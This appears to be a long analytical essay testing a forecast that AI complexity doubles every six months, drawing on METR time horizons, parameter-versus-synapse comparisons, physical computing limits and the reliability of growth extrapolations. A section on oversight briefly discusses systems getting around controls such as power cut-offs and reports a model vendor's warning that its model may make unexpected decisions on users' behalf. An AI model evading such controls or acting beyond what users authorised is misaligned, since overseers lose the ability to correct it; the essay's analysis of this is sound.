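The figure of 1.9 may be too high or too low, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, includes METR's own list of reasons. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes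 understated the effect of new models in practice. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, so "twice as fast" on one index could be a different multiple on another.

Data from other sources point to a smaller speed-up or a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Differences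 between the indexes may explain part of the gap with Anthropic's results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he thinks Anthropic's index contains more programming and Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics.

The amount of code written at Anthropic is indirect evidence of a large effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from standard economic models that a researcher's total output must have more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, up to 12 times faster work, but METR considered these very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People who write code faster may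 still have to wait for experiments to finish, so their total output may increase by less.

### Success rates at work

METR's researchers have acknowledged that their tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes their list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the plot provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

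In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares the plot with data from AI companies. He finds that AI systems complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's horizons give about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

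A gap of this size matters less for a growth forecast than it seems to, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months each. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close such a gap. His more serious claim is that growth at work is much slower. He writes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

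OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, allows a rough check. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The table shows the result of fitting METR's curve to these four rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

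| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The last row is only a rough guide because it lies far outside the data, but it supports Naam. At 80 percent success, the task length hardly grew. At 50 percent, the rate METR normally quotes, it doubled in about five months, more slowly than in METR's tests but still within Potapov's limit. The two doubling times differ because the curve became flatter. According to this fit, agents became much better at long tasks and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

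Differences between kinds of work may explain the flatter curve. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If agents fail at some kinds of work regardless of length, their average success rate on short tasks will stay below 80 percent even while they improve at everything else. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

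Several points favour METR. Naam compares the workplace data with extrapolations from a capability index, whereas the longest 80 percent horizon he cites from METR's own plot is four hours. He also reports that METR had expected a gap. METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume people who know the project, this factor alone would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

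"80 percent success" also has two meanings. METR's 80 percent horizon is roughly the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. A company's success rate is an average over all tasks of a given length, including unusually hard ones, so the horizon measured this way is much shorter. The reanalysis of METR's growth curves estimates that the two definitions give 80 percent horizons that differ by about a factor of ten.

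These corrections would shrink the gap but would not explain why it widened, because a constant factor does not affect a doubling time. A change in the tasks could explain the widening. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and if those tasks are now harder, the success rates understate the progress. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to confirm this explanation or rule it out, but they are a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time of 3.6 months to work in general.

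### Capability and complexity

Lee describes METR's plot as comparing the complexity of tasks, measured by the time a programmer needs to do them. Potapov's prediction is about the complexity of the system that does the tasks, and a long task does not necessarily need a complex system. Adding up a million numbers by hand would take a person weeks, but a very simple program does it in a fraction of a second.

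The time horizon can also change while the model stays the same. METR tested GPT-4o on the same tasks with two different sets of supporting software and got horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. When it changed the tasks, the horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Neither model's parameters had changed, so neither had become more complex by component count or description length.

Horizons can grow much faster than models because an agent that fails less often at each step can complete longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, observes that AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing at each. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after 69 steps. If better training cuts the failure rate to 0.5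 percent, the horizon doubles to 138 steps, even though the network may have the same number of parts as before.

To turn METR's doubling time into one for complexity, a forecaster would need a further premise, that horizon and complexity are linked by a stable rule. The simplest rule is that the horizon h grows as a power of complexity C:

h ∝ C^a

The doubling time of complexity is then *a* times that of the horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, complexity would double within half a year only if *a* were below about 1.7. If complexity means the number of parameters, and this number doubles every 10.4 months, as it would if model size and training text grew in balance, *a* is about 2.9. That value would apply to only one period, because better training methods lengthen the horizon without adding parameters.

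The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances it must counter, so a system that handles a wider range of problems must be able to respond in more ways. The law sets only a minimum number of responses, which depends on how varied the problems are. METR's measure of task length does not capture that variety.

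The number of agents that work together is closer to what Potapov has in mind. According to the Russian article on OpenAI's report, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Each researcher and their agents form a larger system with its own level of control. The number of components in this system can rise quickly, but its description length grows much less because the agents are largely copies of the same model.

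## What doubling every few months would mean over years and decades

Over 20 years, the small gap between METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and Potapov's of half a year compounds to about a hundred-million-fold difference in total growth. For comparison, the table also includes the slower doubling times of two years, which is typical of transistor counts, and 20 years, which is Sharov and Gordon's figure for civilization.

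| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 11 billion-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁰-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | about a million-fold | about a trillion-fold |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 20 years | 1.04-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

If a system with 1,000 parts doubled in size every six months, it would have about a billion parts after ten years and a million times as many, about 10¹⁵, after 20. Half of those 10¹⁵ parts would be added in the last six months.

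### Catching up with the human brain

If a growing system is smaller than some fixed target, the time it needs to catch up is

years to parity = T · log₂(target / current)

where T is the doubling time in years. Every tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings to close.

Kimi K3, an AI model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). It was then the largest model whose parameters anyone could download. The sizes of the leading American models are mostly secret.

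By 2020, AI models already had more parameters than the brain has neurons: GPT-3 had 175 billion. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that these brains support only an average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a study of five women's brains supports an average between 61 and 73 billion. Kimi K3 has at least 28 times as many parameters as even the highest of these estimates.

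Parameters are more like synapses than neurons, though, because a parameter, like a synapse, sets how strongly one unit affects another. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a textbook estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain and other estimates of 1,000 to 30,000 per neuron. A common round-number range is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain, which is 36 to 360 times Kimi K3's parameter count.

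| Gap | T = 3.6 months | T = 6 months | T = 2 years | T = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 10 years | 103 years |
| 100-fold | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 13 years | 133 years |
| 360-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 17 years | 170 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3.0 years | 5.0 years | 20 years | 199 years |

With fast doubling, the exact number of synapses hardly affects the crossing date. The most extreme combinations that Nowinski considers give 1.5 × 10¹³ and 2.1 × 10¹⁵ synapses, a 138-fold range. This range moves the date by only three and a half years at six months per doubling, compared with more than 140 years at 20 years per doubling.

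Kimi K3's predecessor had one trillion parameters in July 2025, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The two models, a year apart, give a doubling time of about eight months. At that rate, the gap would close sometime between 2030 and 2032. But two points are weak evidence, and the next large models were no bigger. MiniMax-M4, announced in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Gigazine's *総パラメーター数2兆7400億の巨大AIモデル「MiniMax-M4」が登場* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, from the same week, has 1.1 trillion, according to Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026).

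### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in about four bits each, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Nowinski calculates that a computer would need 14 bytes to record which two neurons a synapse joins and at which of their terminals, and 46 bytes to add its position and size. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, the shorter record takes about 6 petabytes, about 4,300 times as much as Kimi K3.

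Most of those 14 bytes are addresses. A neural network needs almost no addresses, because its designers connect the units in a regular pattern and a parameter's place in a table shows which units it links. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, allows only one byte for a synapse's strength, which makes 100 terabytes for the brain and cuts the gap to about 70-fold. The gap is therefore 36-fold if one counts connections, about 70-fold if one counts their strengths, and 4,300-fold if one counts the wiring diagram. At six months per doubling, these gaps would close in 2.6, 3.1 and 6 years.

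Most large models also use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and activates 16 of them per token. MiniMax-M4 uses 66 billion parameters per token, about 2.4 percent of its total. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 1,500 times that number. This comparison perhaps overstates the gap, since a brain doesn't use all its synapses at once either.

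Synapses also change throughout life, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. But a trained model can be copied exactly, so one expensive training run can serve millions of users. Parameter and synapse counts reflect neither difference, and equal counts would show only a rough similarity in scale.

### Forecasts of brain-equivalent computing

Brains and computers can also be compared by operations per second, and some forecasts based on this measure are old enough to check. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes how his estimate for the brain rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s.

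The last two estimates start from the retina, whose function researchers understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴, or only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepts that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and assumes that efficient programs could imitate groups of a thousand neurons instead.

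*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), adds an upper estimate that assumes no such savings. Bostrom multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

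| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Fastest machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | by 1997 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | by 2002 |
| Moravec, 1990s, and Bostrom's lower estimate | 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Bostrom's upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | 2018 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | about 2026 |

Both of Bostrom's hardware forecasts came true, though he had cautioned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years.

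*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the source of the table's fourth row. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. A single H100 chip reaches that speed. The last row is AI researcher Tim Dettmers's estimate, which *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes. Dettmers thought 10²¹ operations per second would stay out of reach for the rest of the century. In theory, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 already exceed that, although linking so many chips on a single task wastes much of their speed.

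Forecasts of cheap computing did less well. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. A $999 graphics card from 2025 performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ at ordinary precision, and even at its lowest precision it reaches less than a tenth of the speed Kurzweil expected. Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030 looks much better.

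None of these crossings brought human-level intelligence. The supercomputers of 2005 simulated physics. Part of the reason, as Moravec had anticipated, is that nobody would dedicate a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person. According to Scientific American, Kurzweil also called processing power necessary but not sufficient. When AI systems became good at programming and research, their parameter counts were still well below the brain's synapse count. In one case Kimi describes, Kimi K3 took two hours on an astrophysics project that would normally take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The dates when hardware matched the brain would have been a poor guide to when such abilities would appear.

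### Exceeding existing systems "in few decades"

Potapov expects the new system to exceed existing ones within a few decades. How bold this forecast is depends on what the new system includes and what it has to exceed.

If the new system is made out of existing ones, it exceeds each of them in complexity as soon as it forms. A network that joins a million people and their computers has more parts than any one person or computer in it, and its shortest description is at least about as long as that of its most complex member. A metasystem in Turchin's sense is always made this way, because it includes the subsystems it controls. On this reading, the prediction is true by definition and would hold without any growth, let alone a doubling every six months.

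If a separate system only has to exceed one person without tools, the lower of the two thresholds in Potapov's article, the prediction is easy rather than trivial. Starting from Kimi K3's size, doubling every six months would pass the brain's synapse count within about five years, so decades would be far too long. Twenty to 30 years at this pace is 40 to 60 doublings, which means the system would have to start 10¹² to 10¹⁸ times below its target. For a target of 10¹⁵ synapses, it would start with a thousandth of one part if it took 30 years and about 1,000 parts if it took 20, and a device with 1,000 parts would hardly be a new level of control over human culture.

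The prediction becomes substantial if the target is all human brains combined. The world's 8.3 billion people have roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ synapses. Kimi K3 would need 38 to 41 doublings to match them, which would take 19 to 21 years at six months each or 76 to 83 years at two years each. The six-month rate fits "few decades" well, although Potapov does not make this calculation. Kurzweil predicted a similar amount of growth at a slower rate. He expected $1,000 of computing to match one brain around 2020 and all human brains by 2055, which requires a doubling about once a year.

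Existing systems also keep growing, and the formula above treats them as fixed. If the target doubles every T₂ years and the new system every T₁ years, the time to parity becomes

log₂(target / current) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

A system that doubles every six months gains only one and a half doublings a year on a target that doubles every two years. Catching up therefore takes a third longer than it would if the target stayed fixed. Matching the synapses of everyone alive today and whatever is added to them takes 25 to 28 years. If the system and the target have equal doubling times, the system never catches up.

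It also matters whether copies count. People's brains differ in their wiring, so a description of all of them would be enormously long, whereas a billion copies of one model add almost nothing to the model's description. A demanding version of the prediction would count only the new system's own non-repeating parts, leave out the people and computers it coordinates, and compare the result with all existing systems combined. It would also need a starting date, since Potapov doesn't make clear whether the few decades begin in 2018 or when the new system appears.

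### How soon growth would reach physical limits

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

In this formula k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero (not the doubling time). At room temperature E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erased only one bit, the chip could become 240 million times as efficient before it reached Landauer's bound. If, more realistically, multiplying two numbers erases something like 1,000 bits, the possible gain is 240,000-fold.

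The brain is closer to the bound. With Chaisson's figure of 20 watts and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is about 35 times less than an H100 uses but still millions of times more than the minimum for one bit.

Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics limits how fast any system can change from one state to a clearly different one, and the maximum rate is proportional to the system's energy. A kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a computer would resemble a nuclear explosion, so this is a theoretical limit that no one could reach in practice.

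The table applies the crossing formula to these ceilings. Ranges allow for 1 to 1,000 erased bits, or elementary steps, per operation.

| What grows | Ceiling | Doublings left | At 6 months | At 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, from an H100 | Landauer's bound at room temperature | 18–28 | 9–14 years | 36–56 years |
| Data stored in one kilogram, from the size of Kimi K3 | one bit per atom of silicon | 41 | 20 years | 82 years |
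| Operations per second, from Colossus 2 | Landauer's bound with all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 45–55 | 23–28 years | 90–110 years |
| Operations per second, from Colossus 2 | Landauer's bound with the Sun's entire output | 76–86 | 38–43 years | 152–172 years |
| Operations per second per kilogram, from 10¹⁵ | Lloyd's limit | 109–119 | 54–59 years | 217–237 years |

In less than three decades, a computing system that started at the size of Colossus 2 and doubled every six months would need all the sunlight reaching Earth, even if its chips were as efficient as Landauer's bound allows. Potapov expects his system to overtake the others in about the same time. Limits on money and electricity would almost certainly slow the growth much earlier.

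Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and Charles Bennett later showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything along the way, if it runs slowly and reversibly. The bound is also lower for colder machines. Neither possibility affects Lloyd's limit. The energy limits restrict activity, and a part that only stores a bit erases nothing, so the number of components could keep rising after operations per second had stopped rising, until the system ran out of atoms.

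Expanding into space could not sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Bostrom points out that a civilization expanding no faster than light can occupy a volume that grows only as the cube of the time since it set out. Each doubling therefore takes 26 percent of the time already elapsed. The volume can double in six months only during the first two years, before the expansion has reached the nearest star. After a century, the next doubling takes 26 years. Once a system had packed as much computing as possible into each kilogram, its exponential growth would have to end.

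### Understanding, testing and oversight

Even the human brain, which stays the same size, has so far been too complex to map. Nowinski lists three animals whose wiring has been completely mapped: a worm with 302 neurons, a sea squirt larva with 177 and a fruit fly with 100,000 or more. Imaging a human brain by the method used for the fly would take an estimated 17 million years, although newer X-ray methods might reduce this to a few years. Tracing all the connections in one cubic millimetre of cortex would take about 10,000 person-years.

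Engineers don't have this problem with an AI model, because they can read every parameter from the day it is finished. But a complete list of parameters is not an explanation of what they do together. If a system doubled every six months, the more serious difficulty would be that any explanation soon went out of date. Suppose inspectors examine every part of a system as it stands today and take time d to finish. When they are done, the share of the system they have seen is

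2^(−d/T)

where T is again the doubling time. After a one-year inspection, 75 percent of a system that doubles every six months is new and unexamined. The unexamined share is 90 percent with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 29 percent with two years and about 3 percent with 20 years. To keep it below a tenth at six months per doubling, the inspectors would have to finish in four weeks.

Hiring more inspectors works only for a while. If each inspector can examine a fixed number of parts, the number of inspectors has to quadruple every year, and a team of ten would grow to about ten million in a decade. Interactions between parts make this worse, since the number of possible pairs grows 16-fold a year. Identical copies make inspection easier, because inspectors need to understand only one copy and how the copies affect each other. Inspection work therefore follows description length more closely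 than component count.

Machines could inspect the system, and their number could grow as fast as the system. People would then have to decide how far to trust these machines, whose complexity would also be doubling. In Turchin's terms, the inspecting machines would add a level of control, and people would have to occupy the level above it.

Testing a system from the outside depends less on its size. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, whether it has a hundred parts or a trillion. But this holds only for the version tested, under conditions like those in the trials, so frequent change is a bigger obstacle to testing than complexity. A developer could reduce the problem by freezing one version to test and use while building the next. After a year of testing, the frozen version would be nearly as large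 as the newest one if the system doubles in size every 20 years, but only a quarter as large if it doubles every six months. At the faster rate, competitors might not wait for testing.

People can sometimes oversee a system without understanding all of it. Under Ashby's law, a controller needs responses only to the disturbances that matter to its goal. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without tracking the air molecules. Similarly, a person who can cut off a system's power or refuse it access to a bank account may keep control over some of its most important effects. This works as long as the system cannot get around these controls and people know in advance which effects matter. Both conditions are harder to check in a system that keeps changing.

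Oversight problems can already arise in AI systems without any growth in complexity. Kimi warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and links this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. Mistral, a French AI company, warns that the safeguards on its own servers do not carry over when customers run its open model themselves, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), although the model has the same number of parameters in both places.

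Rapid growth in complexity also would not necessarily make a system more intelligent. The Mistral model has one trillion parameters, yet it ranked above Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large, in blind programming tests. Mistral improved its model through three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which adjusts existing parameters.

Biology has similar cases. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but fewer neurons in the cortex, 6 to 11 billion compared with 12 to 16 billion. Of the five women in the study that Goriely reanalysed, the two with the lightest brains had the most neurons, and none had shown cognitive impairment.

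Power is even less closely tied to complexity, since it depends on what a system can access and what people let it do. A short program that controls the valves of a dam can do more harm than a huge model that only writes text for one cautious reader. Potapov expects uneven progress, with emotional intelligence and humour among the abilities that technology improves least. A system could double in complexity every six months and still be poor at these, or have little influence outside its data centre.

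## How reliable long extrapolations of growth are

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a system doubles every four to eight months. Ten years then contain between 15 and 30 doublings, so the system grows somewhere between 33,000-fold and a billion-fold, and the highest forecast is about 33,000 times the lowest. In general, two doubling times T₁ and T₂ give results after time t that differ by a factor of

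2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

For four and eight months, this factor is less than three after one year and about a billion after 20.

Much smaller errors still matter. If the true doubling time is six months and the estimate is 10 percent too short, a ten-year forecast comes out almost five times too high. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year. That range is fairly narrow, but its two ends differ by a factor of 58 after a decade. Revisions can be larger still. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for training compute, which became 5.7 months once other researchers had added four more years of data. That revision changes a ten-year forecast by a factor of about 19,000.

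Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the doubling time than forecasts of size. Million-fold growth takes 20 doublings, or 6.7 years if size doubles every four months and 13.3 years if it doubles every eight. A forecaster can therefore predict when a system will reach a given size to within a factor of two and still have almost no idea how large it will be in ten years. The predicted date holds only if growth stays exponential until then.

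### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

In logistic growth, the growth rate falls as the quantity N approaches its ceiling K:

growth rate = r(1 − N/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 percent of its ceiling and doubles every six months at first.

| Year | Exponential (% of ceiling) | Logistic (% of ceiling) | Logistic doubling time over the past year |
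|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 6.1 months |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 64 | 39 | 8 months |
| 4 | 256 | 72 | 14 months |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 35 months |

The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling after 3.3 years. At the end of the second year, a forecaster who assumed that the next two years would repeat the last two would expect 14-fold growth. The quantity would actually grow about fivefold over those two years, and hardly at all after that.

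Modis thinks nobody can confuse an exponential with a logistic once the exponential is 15 percent higher, which happens when the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. By then, fewer than three doublings remain before the ceiling. Telling the curves apart even at that point requires accurate data. An estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the exponential is not twice as high as the logistic until the logistic is halfway to its ceiling. A long series of estimates would show the bend sooner than a single one, but not by much if growth is fast.

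The bend may also come without any warning. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-shaped curves with the growth rate

r × min(1, 2 − 2N/K)

The rate stays at r until N reaches half of K, then starts to fall. Curves with different ceilings are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling bends, so no number of perfect measurements before then could tell them apart. Something similar can happen when a new technology spreads, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their purchases may give no information about how many other people will want it.

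A forecaster who fits a logistic anyway will get a ceiling, but it will probably be too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. One logistic forecast from July 2020 gave a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but the actual total was at least ten times higher by the following year. Similarly, in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected oil production to peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. The American peak came on time, but world production kept rising, and in 2018 shale oil pushed American production past its 1970 record.

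Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same bias after making 15,000 to 20,000 fits. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18 percent too low after ten years.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to work out how much data a fit needs. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. By the time half the curve is covered, however, the slowdown is well under way. The rule also applies only if growth is logistic.

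The bias may have affected Modis's own forecasts of a slowdown. In both of his studies of historical milestones, the curve peaked close to the date of publication. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. The largest graphics chip of that year had about 7 billion transistors, which would put the ceiling below 60 billion. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell already has 104 billion.

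None of this supports Potapov's argument much, because the lack of deceleration he cites would look the same whether the ceiling was ten times or a million times today's level.

### Tests against what happened

Researchers can test extrapolation by fitting a trend to old data only and comparing its forecasts with later data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies as different as transistors, solar panels and beer. They collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

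log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. The forecast starts from the latest cost instead of a line through all the points, and the effects of shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond usually gave the model six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced almost 6,400 forecasts. The average squared error in the logarithm of cost grew roughly in proportion to

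h + h²/m

where h is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ. The term h comes from the shocks, which partly cancel out. The term h²/m comes from the error in μ, which is the same every year and so never cancels. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data, and beyond that the error in the trend dominates.

With five yearly changes (m = 5), the typical error in the logarithm is nine times as large after 20 years as after one. A forecast that is typically off by 10 percent after one year would typically be off by a factor of 2.4 after 20. With 16 yearly changes, the error in the logarithm would grow only 6.5-fold over the same period.

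Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to forecast too much or too little progress up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. Their selection of technologies probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because a forecaster could not have known in advance which costs would fall. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. However, they report that their basic results do not depend on which technologies they include.

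They found that faster progress is less predictable, which is their least encouraging result for Potapov. The typical yearly shock is about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. If a complexity measure that doubled every six months followed the same rule, a ten-year forecast from six years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of more than 300 in either direction. The forecast would be million-fold growth, so the outcome could easily be 3,000-fold or 300 million-fold. This is only an illustration, since no technology in the data improved that fast and all the data are on costs, not complexity.

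In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production grows, gave the best forecasts. A formula in which costs fall exponentially over time did nearly as well, because production usually grew exponentially. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for a more elaborate curve, such as Kurzweil's double exponential.

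Agreement between an exponential forecast and one based on Wright's law is not strong evidence that the forecasts are right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, finds that when the exponential forecast is wrong, Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Over longer periods, even the exponential form is doubtful. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times had shrunk in all six, so a constant doubling time did not fit any of them. Three kinds of accelerating curve fitted about equally well: one with a sudden change of rate, a double exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. These curves nearly coincide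 over the period with data but diverge sharply after it. The dates at which the hyperbolas become infinite were too uncertain to be useful.

### Single technologies and bottlenecks

Sharov and Gordon accept that some technologies double in about a year, but think this shows little about civilization as a whole, which they estimate takes 20 years to double. Loans, bonds and stock markets direct money to whichever industry seems to be holding back the rest. That industry grows very fast until it is no longer the bottleneck, and then the money moves elsewhere. A forecaster who looks only at the industry that is currently booming will therefore overestimate how fast civilization grows.

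The argument depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a system has two equally important parts, one doubling every year and the other every 20 years.

| How the parts combine | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is their sum | 513-fold | 524,000-fold | 1 year |
| The total is their product | 1,450-fold | 2.1 million-fold | 11 months |
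| Every job needs both, one after the other | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 20 years |

The sum describes a count of components, in which the fast part soon makes up nearly all of the total. The product describes measures such as the luminosity of the Tevatron collider. By Shiltsev's figures, luminosity doubled ten times as fast as the number of protons, which is one of its factors. In the last row, each part initially takes up half of a job's time. The whole process doubles in speed in just over three years, but the second doubling takes almost 17 because the slow part then takes up nearly all the time.

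Sharov and Gordon's argument is therefore strong if complexity means what a civilization can do. It is weak if complexity means the number of parts, which is the most natural reading of Potapov, because a world full of chips would have an enormous number of parts even if people built houses and tested medicines no faster than before.

A small change to the last model reproduces Sharov and Gordon's two growth rates. Suppose a process has 20 equally long steps, and engineers can double the speed of one step each year, always choosing the slowest. The whole process then takes 20 years to double in speed. The number of steps was chosen to match their figures, since nobody knows how many steps a civilization has. But the model shows how both growth rates can be real at once.

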